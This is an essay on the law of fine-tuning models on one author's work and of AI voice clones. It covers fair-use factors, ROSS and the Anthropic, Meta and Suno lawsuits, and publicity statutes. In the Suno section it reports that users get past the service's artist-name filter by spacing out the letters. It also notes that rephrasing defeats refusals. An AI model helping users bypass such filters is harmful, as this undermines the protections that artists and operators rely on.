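Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, explain that resemblance and competition alone don't give an author a legal claim. In their example, a thousand people could read Barbara Cartland's romances, write novels like them and sell every copy without infringing her copyright, because copyright protects her sentences and they would be taking only her style. Someone who trains a model on the novels may also want only the style, but has to copy the sentences to get it.

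The reader study involved copying the books several times, including when the ebooks were converted to plain text and when passages were uploaded to OpenAI. Buying a book doesn't give the buyer a general right to copy it, so an American model builder without a licence needs fair use as a defence, even if the finished model never repeats a sentence from the book.

A copyright claim belongs to the copyright owner, who may not be the person imitated. Hollie Mengert could sue over Ogbogu Kalu's model only for pictures whose copyright she still held. Disney and her other clients could sue over the illustrations they owned, even if she had agreed to the model.

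No court appears to have decided whether someone may train a model on a single author's or artist's work. The closest ruling on an adapter comes from Hangzhou, China, where a court in 2024 held a website partly responsible for a user's adapter of the television superhero Ultraman. That case involved a company's character rather than an artist's body of work. US courts haven't settled the broader question either, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The law on single-author models therefore has to be inferred from cases about general models and one about a legal search engine.

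### The four factors and one person's complete works

Narrowing a model to one author mainly changes the purpose of the copying. Judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. In 2023 the US Supreme Court considered a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine for a story about Prince. The Court held that this use served essentially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, and that Warhol's different style was not enough to justify it.

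A developer can argue that a general model serves purposes different from a novel's, such as drafting letters, answering questions and writing code. That argument is much harder to make for a model trained on Han Kang's books to produce more fiction like hers. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office considered training on a large and varied collection often transformative. In a passage that Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, it added that fine-tuning usually narrows what a model can do and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original work.

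The number of authors in a training set doesn't determine the purpose of the training. A scholar could train a model on one novelist's work to test whether the novelist wrote an anonymous story, which would have little in common with selling novels. A company could also train a model on the work of 500 romance writers solely to produce romances.

The nature of the copied work, another fair use factor, depends less on whether the builder copies one person's work or everybody's. Novels and paintings are highly creative, which counts against fair use in either case. Private letters and emails are often less creative, but judges usually give unpublished work more protection.

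Judges compare the amount copied with each work, not with an author's whole career. By that measure, a builder who takes an author's complete works copies no more than the developer of a general model, who also copies whole novels. Both also have to show that they took no more than their purpose required, which could be harder for the builder of a single-author model. Training a general model takes enormous amounts of text, but in the reader study, authors with small training sets were about as easy to imitate as the rest. A novelist with twenty books could therefore argue that the builder needed only two, although the evidence for this is still thin.

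The effect on the market is the most disputed factor. An author can lose sales if the model reproduces the book, lose licence fees if the developer doesn't pay, or lose readers to AI-generated books that copy no sentences. The two federal judges who ruled on book training in June 2025 both refused to count lost fees for training licences. Any unlicensed use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting that fee would assume that the owner was entitled to it.

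The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, disagrees. In a brief in the litigation against OpenAI, it argues that robust markets for training licences already exist and that courts should recognise harm to them. A licence for a single-author model is easier to imagine than one for a general model because the buyer has to negotiate with only one author or publisher. That makes a market more practical but doesn't remove the circularity.

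### Market dilution

The Copyright Office thought that market dilution could count against fair use even when the competing works don't copy any wording. It gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones used to train the model. It said that output in a similar style could also harm the market. The Office acknowledged that this reading was "uncharted territory", and its views don't bind judges.

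Judge William Alsup rejected the idea in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. He compared their complaint to objecting that teaching children to write creates competition. He found that the training was fair use because Anthropic had used the books to create something different, not to replace them. That description fits a general chatbot better than a model sold to write new Han Kang novels.

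EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that Alsup treated the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a central library as a separate use and did not excuse them. Anthropic had taken at least seven million books from two pirate collections and later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Someone building a model of one novelist faces the same problem on a smaller scale if they download her books from a pirate site. Buying the books removes that objection but doesn't make the training fair use.

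Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He ruled for Meta because the authors hadn't produced enough evidence of harm, but he accepted the theory of dilution, writing that "indirect substitution is still substitution." He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because teaching children doesn't give one person a tool for producing countless competing books.

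According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Chhabria's opinion gives future plaintiffs four things to establish:

- The model can produce competing books, now or in the near future.
- Those books compete in the markets where the plaintiffs sell theirs.
- The competition reduces sales noticeably, and may do so more as models improve.
- The threat is greater if developers may copy the plaintiffs' books than if they may not.

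A single-author model differs most from a general one on the requirement to show that copying increases the threat. Suppose a writer loses 1,000 sales a year to AI novels, and would have lost 980 of them even if the developer had left her books out of the training data. Copying her books then accounts for only 20 lost sales. Now suppose she loses 300 sales to a model trained on her books alone, and would have lost 100 to imitations from a general model. Copying then accounts for 200. The general model does her more damage in total, but copying accounts for only 2% of that damage, compared with two-thirds of the damage from the single-author model.

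The reader study supplies part of the evidence for such a claim. In general readers' judgments, training on an author's work improved the likeness much more than the quality, so the author could more confidently attribute the likeness to copying. However, the general model used for comparison was probably also trained on the same authors' books originally. A proper test would need a general model trained without them. Nobody has measured how many sales a closer likeness would win.

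### Are famous authors safer?

Chhabria expected dilution to affect authors unequally. AI novels would probably replace few books by an established writer such as Agatha Christie, because her readers want her books in particular. But they might stop an unknown writer, "the next Agatha Christie", from attracting attention or earning enough to keep writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are more exposed than Chhabria supposed. A distinctive voice is much of what such authors sell, and readers in the study preferred AI imitations of those voices to imitations written by humans. The AI imitations are also cheap. But Chhabria's argument depends on readers who seek out a particular author's books, so a blind test doesn't refute it.

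The disagreement comes partly from treating two kinds of competition as one. Models trained to imitate one author mostly threaten authors with a following, because a publisher has little reason to train a model on an unknown novelist. An unknown novelist is more likely to go unnoticed among thousands of books from general models. Chhabria could be right about the effect of those books and still have underestimated the threat from a model built to imitate Christie.

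### The argument against fair use for author-specific models

Ginsburg and her co-authors conclude that training a model on all or a substantial number of one author's works should not be fair use if people use the model to emulate that author. They argue that "humans read; AI systems copy", and that judges should consider all the economic effects of that copying. They would count the harm from books that the copying enables and that take the author's readers, even if those books don't infringe copyright.

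The team thinks developers of general models have a stronger claim to fair use, because those models aren't aimed at particular authors and have many uses that don't threaten authors' sales. But the same models can imitate an author on request, and general readers liked the results. The team therefore suggests allowing copyrighted books in general training data if developers block imitations of individual authors, except for parody. It also suggests making fair use depend on a prominent label telling buyers the text came from AI.

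Critics can object that this protects style indirectly, because an author who can't stop a human from writing a similar novel could stop a model from doing so by suing over the copies used in training. Ginsburg and her co-authors would reply that the author is asserting the ordinary right to control copying, and that style matters only in measuring the harm. The distinction is coherent, but in practice authors could still prevent machine imitations of their style unless the builder had a licence or some other lawful way to train the model.

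Another difficulty is that their rule depends on how people use a model after it is trained. The researchers used their author models for a study, but a publisher could have used the same models to fill an online shop. Judges can distinguish those uses when they know about both, but someone who posts an adapter online may not know whether scholars, fans or publishers are using it. How the builder advertises and shares the file would be useful evidence of its intended purpose.

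The distinction between training and prompting may also become harder to defend. A user who pastes all of an author's novels into a prompt also copies them. If the law penalised only fine-tuning, publishers could switch to long prompts. A rule about copying an author's work to produce competing imitations would cover both methods, though an author would struggle to find out what a stranger had pasted into a chatbot.

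The proposed safeguards also have gaps. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that users can get around a refusal by rephrasing the request, and people who host open models themselves can run them without filters. Labels may not protect authors either if the AI books are cheap enough.

The evidence of lost sales is the weakest part of the author's case. A judge who accepts market dilution in principle could still rule for the model's builder, as Judge Chhabria did for Meta, if the author can show only that readers liked a 450-word passage.

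### ROSS Intelligence

The most closely related appellate decision concerns a company that trained an AI system on a competitor's material. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in judges' opinions. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from those opinions. On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use.

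According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes and usually labelled the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote as the "great" answer. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes whose wording the questions followed so closely that no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.

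ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, only public court opinions. The judges accepted that training on the headnotes "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, so the judges found the use minimally transformative at best. This reasoning would help a novelist whose publisher uses a model to produce rival novels, because the publisher couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that readers never see the training text.

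The judges also rejected ROSS's argument that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that they considered each headnote a complete work. By the same logic, someone who copies all of Jhumpa Lahiri's novels can't excuse the copying by saying that the novels are a tiny part of her publisher's catalogue.

In other ways a novelist would have a stronger case than Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short, largely factual and close to the judicial opinions they summarise, which nobody owns. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges' handling of merger, the rule that copyright can't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection would hardly apply to a novel, because a novelist can express the same idea in many ways.

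The analogy is weakest on substitution. ROSS advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. At the appeal hearing, ROSS conceded that its product and Westlaw's were "at some level" the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A lawyer can find the same case with either search engine, but a new novel in Han Kang's style doesn't contain the story of *The Vegetarian*, and a fan could buy both.

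In April 2026, the same appeals court had held that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, probably made fair use of private technical standards that it republished word for word. The standards were part of the law, and their owner had failed to prove that the database was taking away its customers. A novelist who brought no sales figures would have a similar problem proving substitution, although the publisher could at least argue that a copied novel serves no comparable public purpose.

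ROSS's system also didn't write anything. The judges emphasised this, and Thomson Reuters itself had told them that "This is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. It isn't clear whether this difference helps AI developers or authors. A developer could argue that a model that writes new prose is more transformative than a search engine, while an author could argue that new prose is what competes with novels. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised the trial judge's earlier ruling in the case for making the same distinction without explaining why it mattered.

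A builder's best reply may be the necessity defence that failed for ROSS. In several software cases, judges had allowed a company to copy a rival's code because it had no other way to reach the unprotected parts that made programs work together. ROSS, however, could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges in its case wrote. A builder who wants a model to imitate Han Kang has no such alternative, and could argue that her style is unprotected and that copying her novels is the only way for a machine to learn it.

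Judges might still reject this argument, because the software cases protected programmers who needed compatible products, and readers have no comparable need for AI-generated novels in Han Kang's style. The builder could also hire a person to imitate her without copying anything. Even so, the ROSS decision leaves room for the argument, because the company copied for convenience rather than out of need.

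Courts outside Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands don't have to follow the Third Circuit. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in pending AI cases almost immediately. In the most prominent of these, Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is considering whether OpenAI's training was fair use. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on November 6, 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers reply that unlicensed copying has produced competing products. A ruling on those general models could settle much of the law on dilution without deciding how it applies when a builder targets one writer.

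### Whether the weights are a copy

If a model's weights are a copy of a book, a person who shares the model distributes that copy, and each download makes another. An author could sue over the file without showing who trained it or where. If the weights aren't a copy, the author has to rely on what happened during training or on text the model later produces.

OpenAI told the Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. Liu and colleagues quote both statements and regard their own recall experiments as compelling evidence against them. They also cite A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that a model that has memorised a work is legally a copy of it even before anyone asks for the text.

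A fine-tuned model could plausibly count as a copy of a book under the broad American definition, which covers an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work with the help of a machine. A music file is a copy of a song under this definition, although it contains only numbers. However, a music file plays the whole song every time, while the fine-tuned models needed many attempts and produced long passages from only some of the books. The argument is strong for *Coraline* but weak for books from which the models produced only scattered phrases.

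Courts in England and Germany reached different results within a week of each other in November 2025. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy and that bringing it into the country was therefore unlawful. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they didn't store Getty's pictures. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

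In Munich, GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced much of the text in response to simple requests. The regional court ruled that the model's weights contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though the model stored them as numbers representing probabilities. German law allows some copying for automated text analysis, but the judges held that this exception didn't cover keeping the lyrics in the model. The decision was open to appeal.

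GEMA could get recognisable lyrics out of the model, whereas Getty's remaining claim didn't depend on recovering particular pictures from the weights. An English judge might therefore treat a model that reproduces a novel differently from Stable Diffusion. The English ruling also offers little protection to someone who trains an adapter on an illustrator's work in Britain, because that person has copied the pictures there, and Getty had to abandon its claim about such copying.

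An adapter works only with a base model, which raises the further question of whether the adapter itself stores an author's books. An 80,000-word novel takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, so 22 novels would need about 11 megabytes. A typical adapter is tens of megabytes, so it could hold that much text, but this doesn't show that it does.

If an adapter trained on Murakami's novels caused a model to reproduce passages by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the adapter would make Coates's words easier to retrieve without containing them. Coates might accuse the adapter's maker of helping users to infringe, but the copy would be in the base model. Murakami could have a stronger claim that the adapter contained his text. To prove it, his lawyers would need to run the same prompts on the base model with and without the adapter and find long passages of his that appeared only with it. Even those passages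 might already have been in the base model, with the adapter only making them easier to retrieve, so the clearest evidence would come from a book of his published after the base model's training ended.

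## Rights in a person's name, voice and likeness

American copyright law protects a recording of a singer, but it lets anyone make a new recording that sounds just like it. The output of a voice clone singing new words might not copy any recording, so a performer who objects to the clone usually has to rely on a different law, mainly the right of publicity, which each state defines for itself.

### Sound-alikes before AI

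In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture.

Midler sued, and in 1988 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that she had a claim under California law. It held that a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000. The judges relied on older judge-made law because they thought California's statute on the use of a person's voice covered only the actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. On this reasoning, Midler would also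 have had a claim if the agency had used an AI clone of her voice.

Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in advertisements, sued the snack company Frito-Lay over a Doritos commercial in which a singer imitated his gravelly voice. In 1992 the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Frito-Lay argued that the jury might have punished it for copying a style, which anyone may do. The court disagreed because the trial judge had told jurors that people who knew Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing, not just been reminded of him.

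A good voice clone could meet that standard. Listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues usually thought a clone and its real speaker were the same person, although they didn't know the speakers. A song that only shares the mood and instruments of a Waits record would not meet it.

Californian law doesn't always require such a close likeness. Also in 1992, the Ninth Circuit let the game show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement with a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a letter board like the one on her programme. The robot had neither her face nor her voice, but viewers could tell whom it represented. A musician could cite this decision to argue that a computer imitation takes their identity even if it doesn't copy their voice exactly.

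The Midler rule requires deliberate imitation, so a chance resemblance isn't enough. In 2024 OpenAI said it would stop using one of ChatGPT's voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson called it "eerily similar" to hers, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actor and wasn't an imitation. Johansson said she had earlier declined the company's request to provide a voice. Midler's case also began with a declined request. OpenAI withdrew the voice without a court deciding whether it had hired a sound-alike.

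### Voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage would have struggled to use the Midler rule because they are working voice actors rather than stars. Anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 to record scripts. The actors say the clients told Lehrman the recordings were for academic research and told Sage they were for test versions of radio advertisements. Lehrman and Sage allege that the clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells artificial voices, and that Lovo then sold clones of the actors' voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

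In July 2025 J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, decided which of their claims could proceed. The most important claim he allowed was under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids companies to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. He also allowed the claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices, and a narrow copyright claim about the use of Sage's original recordings.

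The judge dismissed the claim that the clones themselves infringed copyright, because copyright in a recording doesn't cover an imitation of its sound. He also dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training on the recordings, because the actors hadn't explained well enough how the training did so. Their trademark claims failed too, since customers valued the voices for their sound and not as a sign of who was speaking. He let the remaining claims go forward without deciding whether Lovo was liable.

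The dismissed trademark claims show why anonymous voice work is hard to protect. A company gains from using Michael Caine's voice because people know it is his, but nobody bought the "Kyle Snow" voice to hear Paul Lehrman. Lehrman still lost control of his voice and perhaps some work, and only a law that protects ordinary people's voices can do much about that.

### Clones in Tokyo, Beijing, Berlin and Mumbai

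An anonymous TikTok account used a voice like that of the well-known Japanese actor Kenjiro Tsuda to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and similar subjects. The videos earned roughly $3,000 to $4,700 a month, according to *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (V, 2026). Tsuda sued TikTok in November 2025 to have them removed.

TikTok called the narrator a "generic male voice" and noted that the uploader claimed to have trained the AI on a friend's voice. An actor would find it difficult to disprove that claim without access to the model, but Tsuda had evidence from viewers, who often remarked on the resemblance.

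On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's case against TikTok because the account to be deleted was already gone. But the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, wrote that a voice is "symbolic of individual personality", like a portrait. She considered that using Tsuda's voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringed his publicity rights. This was the first Japanese ruling to recognise such a right in a voice. It gives other actors a useful argument, but it doesn't establish what a platform must do while a disputed account is still online.

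The Beijing Internet Court had gone further in April 2024. A voice actor whom the court identified only as Yin had made recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software company that used them to make and sell a text-to-speech voice. The defendants argued that the media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court ruled that this didn't include the right to let someone make an AI version of Yin's voice. It ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

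China's Civil Code protects voices under its rules on portraits. The Beijing judges decided that listeners could recognise Yin from the artificial voice's timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Their ruling therefore gives a legal answer on whether consent to a recording covers a clone, a question the Lovo actors also raised.

A regional court in Berlin ruled in August 2025 that a YouTuber had violated the general right of personality of Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German. The YouTuber had used an AI voice resembling Lehmann's in two political videos that also promoted an online shop. The court saw no relevant difference between an AI imitation and a human impersonator. It rejected the defence of satire because the videos used Lehmann's voice without making fun of him. The YouTuber had to pay €4,000, based on the licence fee Lehmann could have charged.

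A sum like that may not deter anyone whose videos are profitable. It compensates the actor as if for an unpaid booking, although the actor might have refused the job at any price because of the videos' politics.

In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the playback singer Arijit Singh an interim order against several defendants, including services that offered AI versions of his voice. The judge considered that providing a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's, without the celebrity's permission, violates the celebrity's rights. The court made the order before a full trial, so it is weaker authority than a final judgment.

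These rulings depend mainly on whether people recognise the performer and what the defendant did with the voice. Courts could therefore treat a clone made from a ten-second sample the same as one from a model trained for hours on one actor. Training on one person's voice matters more as evidence, because a maker with a folder of Tsuda's recordings on their computer would have difficulty claiming that the voice was a friend's.

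### Isbell v. Suno

Those cases involved voices that someone had chosen to sell or publish. Jason Isbell's lawsuit against the music generator Suno concerns whether a general model uses a musician's identity simply by responding to the musician's name. Isbell, an American singer-songwriter who has won six Grammy awards, sued in a Boston federal court on August 31, 2026, along with the musicians David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* reports that the suit contains 17 counts but no copyright claim, and that the musicians don't claim to own any style or genre.

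The musicians object to what Suno produces when a user types only an artist's name. For "jason isbell", it returned an Americana song called "Paper Bell", with a description and a cover picture of a country scene. The *Class Action Complaint* calls the name a "retrieval key" that unlocks attributes stored in the model. The musicians argue that this is Suno's own conduct, because Suno built the ability before any user typed a prompt and sells subscriptions to the product.

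Suno says that it doesn't label its training data with artists' names and that filters block those names in prompts. In its November motion to dismiss, it said that the system converts a name into musical descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians reply that users can get round the filter by putting spaces between the letters, and that marketers paid by Suno have published tutorials on doing so.

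In *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, Klein (2026) reports that Suno's defence compares a prompt to a studio producer's request for more of a "Jason Isbell vibe". Suno argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers using a name to describe a sound. It also argues that Congress deliberately left artistic style unprotected, so states can't protect it under a different legal label.

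Suno's comparison is persuasive for many of the examples. A song with an acoustic guitar and a country accent might remind people of Isbell, but it could also remind them of dozens of other singers. That resemblance wouldn't be enough under the test in the Waits case. Calle's example is weaker still as a claim about voice, because he plays the saxophone, and "latin jazz with a swinging mambo pulse" describes many records besides his.

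The Buddy Guy example is more serious. The complaint alleges that his name alone produced vocals with the timbre, register and phrasing of the blues singer's recordings. If listeners who know him would think he was singing, the vocals imitate him and not just his genre. But the musicians' lawyers chose the examples, and their description of a song isn't evidence of what listeners would hear.

An experiment could test Suno's account that a singer's name is merely shorthand for the tags its filter substitutes. Someone could use Suno to make one set of songs from the name and another from only those tags, then ask fans to identify the singer in both sets. If fans identified the singer equally often in both, Suno's account would be right. If they recognised the singer only in the songs made from the name, the model would have to be using something more personal than a genre.

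The musicians amended their complaint on November 24, adding 16 plaintiffs and tests of v6, a model that Suno released in September. The new plaintiffs include the country group The Chicks and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. One test resembles, perhaps deliberately, Midler's dispute with Ford. The testers generated a song with the prompt "The Chicks", saved its vocals as a reusable voice, and gave that voice the line "Have you driven a Ford lately". This produced two short jingles in layered female harmonies. The test shows how easily a user could make such an advertisement, though the testers supplied the slogan and Ford was not involved.

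In another test, the prompt "Willie Colon" produced salsa songs, and some of their lyrics included his name with the accent the tester had left out. This is hard to explain if the system replaces every name with general tags. But it is weak evidence that the model can play like him, because a program that writes lyrics could have learned the spelling of his name from ordinary text.

Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only licensed music, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The musicians answer that a record label can license a recording but not the performer's identity. Suno's licensing deal with Warner Music gives participating artists control over the use of their voices and names, which suggests that the companies treat identity as separate from the recording. Isbell gets no such control because the protection covers only those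 artists.

Earlier cases support both sides on whether copyright law overrides these claims. In the Midler and Waits cases, the appeals court allowed the claims because copyright doesn't cover a voice itself. In 2006, the same court rejected a claim by the singer Debra Laws, whose label had licensed part of one of her recordings for a Jennifer Lopez song, because she was really objecting to the use of the recording, which copyright governs. Suno's position would be stronger if the judge treated the case as a dispute over training on recordings than if the judge focused on new performances that sound like the plaintiffs.

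When a defendant raises free speech, California's courts ask whether the work adds enough new expression to the celebrity's likeness. In 2011 a state appeals court ruled against the makers of a video game that let players make realistic figures of the band No Doubt perform other people's songs. The figures were doing what had made the band famous. A realistic clone of Isbell singing a new song would have the same problem, but a new Americana song in an unfamiliar voice would not. The Boston court isn't bound by Californian free speech rulings, and the plaintiffs rely on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, so they could win under some and lose under others.

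On November 25, the day after the musicians filed an amended complaint, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. 송 (2026), in *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발*, notes that the text of the order was not yet public and that the denial reportedly referred to the amended complaint. An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so a judge can deny a motion to dismiss the original for that reason alone, and the defendant can then file another. The denial is therefore no evidence that Kelley accepts the musicians' theory, though some reports say she has already sided with them. Houghton writes that she denied the motion in light of the new filing, but still treats the denial as a sign of growing liability for name prompts.

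The amendment fixes some weaknesses. Suno had objected that the four original plaintiffs invoked the laws of several states where none of them lived, and that none of them represented a dead musician. The larger group of plaintiffs includes residents of ten more states and two musicians' widows.

### Voiceprints

Some of the claims against Suno rest on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone by voice. The musicians allege that Suno calculated and stored individual singers' pitch patterns, resonances and breathing. The *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), from an earlier Illinois lawsuit, combines similar claims with copyright ones. Suno has asked Kelley to dismiss the Illinois claim or pause it until the earlier case ends.

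This law appeals to plaintiffs because it may avoid the fair use defence, the law professor Matthew Kugler suggests in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. He also calls the claims novel. Suno can argue that measuring a voice to make music is different from recording an identity. The musicians argue that data on this scale could match an unknown voice to its singer. The speaker encoders in many voice cloning systems fit the law more clearly because developers train them to tell people apart.

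Training a model on one person usually increases legal risk, but it reduces the potential damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The law provides at least $1,000 for each person whose voiceprint a company negligently collected without consent. A company that took voiceprints from 10,000 singers would risk at least $10 million, compared with at least $1,000 for someone who committed the same kind of violation when modeling one singer.

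### Tools made to copy a particular person

Most publicity laws cover the use of someone's identity in advertising or trade. A fan who uploads a free adapter that imitates a singer, but never publishes a song made with it, might not be liable under them. Tennessee closed this gap with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. It covers simulated voices as well as real ones, and applies to people who distribute cloning technology as well as those who publish clones.

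The rule on technology covers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. It applies even if the distributor gives the tool away. Coverage therefore explicitly depends on how narrow the tool's purpose or function is. An adapter that makes a general model imitate Dolly Parton's singing has hardly any other function, whereas the general model can produce many other voices.

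The proposed federal NO FAKES Act draws a similar line. The version that senators reintroduced in April 2025 would cover products and services that are primarily designed to produce unauthorised digital replicas of specifically identified people, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. Congress used the same structure in a 1998 law against tools for breaking the digital locks on films and music. The aim is to ban tools built for a forbidden purpose, which have few legitimate uses, without losing the legitimate uses of every other tool that could be misused.

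A digital replica under the bill must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. The bill makes exceptions for news, commentary and parody, and gives heirs control for up to 70 years after the person's death. A living adult's licence would have to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and could last no more than ten years, which would help actors who might otherwise sign away their voices for life.

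The primary purpose test is easy to apply to an adapter that imitates one person, but harder to apply to a tool that can copy many, such as a single file containing a hundred actors' voices. The federal bill allows for this with the phrase "individual or individuals", but the Tennessee rule refers to one particular person, so a defendant could argue that no single actor was the file's main purpose. A court could still treat each voice as a separate tool, particularly if users select the actors by name.

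The primary purpose test is even harder to apply to instant cloning services. Their main function is copying people, but they target no particular person until a customer uploads a voice. A narrow reading of the law would not cover them, so the test can exclude the technology behind much voice fraud while covering an adapter that a few fans use for jokes.

Elvis Presley's representatives are now trying to apply the Tennessee law to a general model. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, an analysis written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), describes a suit that they and several music publishers filed against Suno in California on November 6, 2026. The representatives reportedly invoke the law's rules on technology, on using a person's identity and on distributing a simulated voice. The technology claim depends on what the model is mainly for, and it looks like the weakest of the three because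 Suno makes songs in many styles and voices. The representatives could argue that the function of a name prompt is to produce Elvis, but that would treat one use of the product as the whole product. The other two claims avoid this difficulty because they concern what Suno does with Elvis's identity.

A maker can't avoid the test by choosing a vague label. An adapter called "smoky country alto" still has the function of producing Dolly Parton's voice if listeners recognise her every time, although the label would make it harder for her to find. A voice blended from ten singers until nobody can recognise any of them should be lawful, even though its maker used recordings of all ten.

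None of these rules protects a writer's style. A model trained on Han Kang's novels doesn't produce her voice or face, so neither the Tennessee rule nor the federal bill covers it. In a 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law but advised against extending it to artistic style. A novelist or illustrator can still object when someone uses their name to sell an imitation, which is why Julia Angwin's complaint against Grammarly's owner is mainly about the use of her name. Hollie Mengert would have had fewer grounds for complaint under these laws after Ogbogu Kalu removed her name from his model.

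### Rights for people who aren't famous

Publicity law began with celebrities, and in many places it still protects the commercial value of a famous identity. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright law to instead give everyone, famous or not, the right to stop others from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and would include exceptions for parody and satire.

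Copyright law is a little odd as a place for this right, because it usually protects works that people create, and people don't create their own faces. The practical advantage is that a person could demand the removal of a deepfake without proving that it had damaged their reputation or that their face had commercial value. But the proposal concerns sharing, so it wouldn't cover someone who makes a clone and keeps it private. It also has no rule like Tennessee's about distributing the tool used to make a clone.

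Several governments have turned to criminal law to deal with sexual images. The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers computer-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

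The Act therefore helps the classmate or colleague whom publicity law leaves unprotected, but only once someone publishes or threatens to publish an image. It doesn't punish an adult who makes a sexual deepfake of another adult in private, or a person who supplies the model. A 2025 British law made it an offence in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, and a separate offence to ask someone else to create one. The second offence fits the requests on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied.

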